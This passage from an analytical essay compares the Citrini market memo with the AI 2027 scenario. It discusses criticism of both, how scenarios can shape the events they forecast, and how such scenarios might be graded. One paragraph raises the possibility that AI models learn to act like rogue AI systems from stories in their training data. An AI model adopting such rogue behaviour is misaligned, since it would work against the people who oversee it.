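The economist Tyler Cowen was also critical. Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times tended to agree with the critics but thought a milder version of the scenario could be right. Robert Allen, the economist who named the "Engels' pause", a period around 1800 when British output per person grew while wages stagnated, told Armstrong that Britain and the US have been in another such pause since the early 1970s. This supports Citrini's worry about who benefits from growth, but decades of slow wage growth are very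 different from a collapse within two years.

The dispute counts in favour of the memo as a partial scenario, because Citrini set out the causal chain clearly enough for critics to find its weakest step within days.

### Scenarios that change what they describe

People have long used scenarios both to understand events and to influence them, as Shell did when it circulated its warnings about OPEC. Kokotajlo hopes that readers of *AI 2027* will help prevent its worse ending. He compares keeping quiet about the danger to refusing to mention a cliff in case the bus driver speeds up.

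He also worries about the opposite effect. AI companies could put *AI 2027* in their pitches to investors, or cite its race with China as a reason to cut corners on safety. He told Sun that this keeps him up at night "a bit", but he argues that companies would find another excuse if the scenario didn't exist. That may be true, but if readers mostly use a scenario to justify what they already wanted to do, it won't prevent much either, so his hope depends on readers who haven't made up their minds.

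Sun also raised the possibility that AI models might learn to behave like the rogue systems in stories in their training data. Kokotajlo replied that developers should remove such stories, but that nobody should trust an AI whose good behaviour depends on not having read them.

A scenario about markets can affect events more directly. In Citrini's memo, companies whose shares have fallen by 40% to 60% cut staff and buy AI because their boards demand a response. A memo that lowers share prices therefore pushes companies towards the future it describes, although a 1% fall in the market is far too small to do this. Citrini also had an interest in which way prices moved. Eleven days before the memo, it had argued that investors were moving money from software to physical goods, and had recommended companies that would benefit. Readers should know about this interest, though it doesn't show that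 Citrini wrote the memo to move prices.

These effects make scenarios harder to grade, a problem related to the RAND report's warning that forecasts can shape events. Suppose a scenario describes spies stealing Larkfield's best model in 2027. Officials read it and tighten security, and no theft occurs. The theft may have had a 60% chance, which the warning cut to 20%, or the chance may always have been 20% and the authors were too alarmed. Both explanations give an 80% chance of no theft, so the outcome can't show which is right. Conversely, a story about a race can encourage one, and its authors may then get credit for foresight.

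Authors could reduce the ambiguity by recording two probabilities before publication, one assuming that nobody acts on the scenario and one allowing for the reaction they expect. Graders would still need evidence of who acted and why. The ambiguity is probably a minor problem for the parts of *AI 2027* that its authors have graded so far, since publishing the scenario is unlikely to have affected benchmark scores much. It will matter more for the chapters about governments.

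### The charge of unearned authority

Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang argue that *AI 2027* hides how much people can still influence the outcome, and that it relies on its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. Sun, who summarises their critique, also cites Ben Recht's complaint that forecasts mix evidence with advocacy. Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told the New York Times that the forecast didn't seem to be "grounded in scientific evidence". Gary Marcus objects that the darker ending needs eight separate developments. His multiplication was unsound, but a smooth story does make it easy to overlook how many things have to happen.

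The *AI 2027* team replies that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", and that being concrete lets people work out later who was right. Kokotajlo adds that experts who never write down their expectations escape criticism when they are wrong. The team has also invited sceptics to bet. One of them, Jan Kulveit, will pay $800 if *AI 2027* proves as accurate by April 2028 as Kokotajlo's unfinished scenario from 2021, and will receive $100 if it doesn't. The bet makes sense for Kulveit only if he thinks the newer scenario has less than a one-in-nine chance of matching the older one's accuracy.

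Precise scenarios are easier to check than vague warnings, which is a good reason to prefer them. But this doesn't answer the objection to the narrative form, because a list of dated forecasts would be just as easy to check as a story and much less persuasive. Precision doesn't guarantee accountability either. Citrini's invented headlines have exact dates and figures, but the disclaimer allows the firm to say that it never predicted any of them. *AI 2027* calls its scenario a best guess, which exposes it to more criticism and makes its precision more useful.

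### Would a rough sketch be safer?

Readers might be less likely to take a visibly unfinished scenario as a prediction, because it lacks the polish, charts and research supplements that give *AI 2027* its authority. *What 2026 Looks Like* may be an example. Kokotajlo said the draft was incomplete when he published it, and it caused no comparable confusion about dates. But it also had no famous co-author or publicity campaign, so its roughness may not be the reason.

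A partial scenario can still seem complete to readers, as the Citrini memo did. It was narrow, stopped in the middle of the crisis and began with a clear disclaimer, but it was a polished imitation of a real market report. DePorre noticed the disclaimer and still thought the memo had frightened investors. The psychological experiments are also a reason for concern, since merely imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely.

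Many people also see a full scenario only in shortened form, through a headline, an interview or a title. Douthat's introduction reduced *AI 2027* to a date and two extreme outcomes. Short versions usually lose the caveats first, so a writer who starts with a sketch should put the most important caveat in the same sentence as the claim.

Showing several sketches together may work better than leaving a single sketch looking rough. In sessions Kokotajlo has helped run, participants spend three hours writing scenarios, then hang them on a wall in order from the fastest AI progress to the slowest. Viewers can see that the scenarios conflict, so at most one can be right in detail.

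Researchers could test these ideas by giving people the same short scenario as a polished web page, as a draft with marked gaps, or beside two sketches that contradict it. They would then ask readers how likely the authors think the scenario is and, separately, how likely the readers themselves think it is. The first answer would show whether readers had misunderstood the authors, and the second whether the story had influenced them anyway, as it could have influenced investors who knew that Citrini's memo was fiction.
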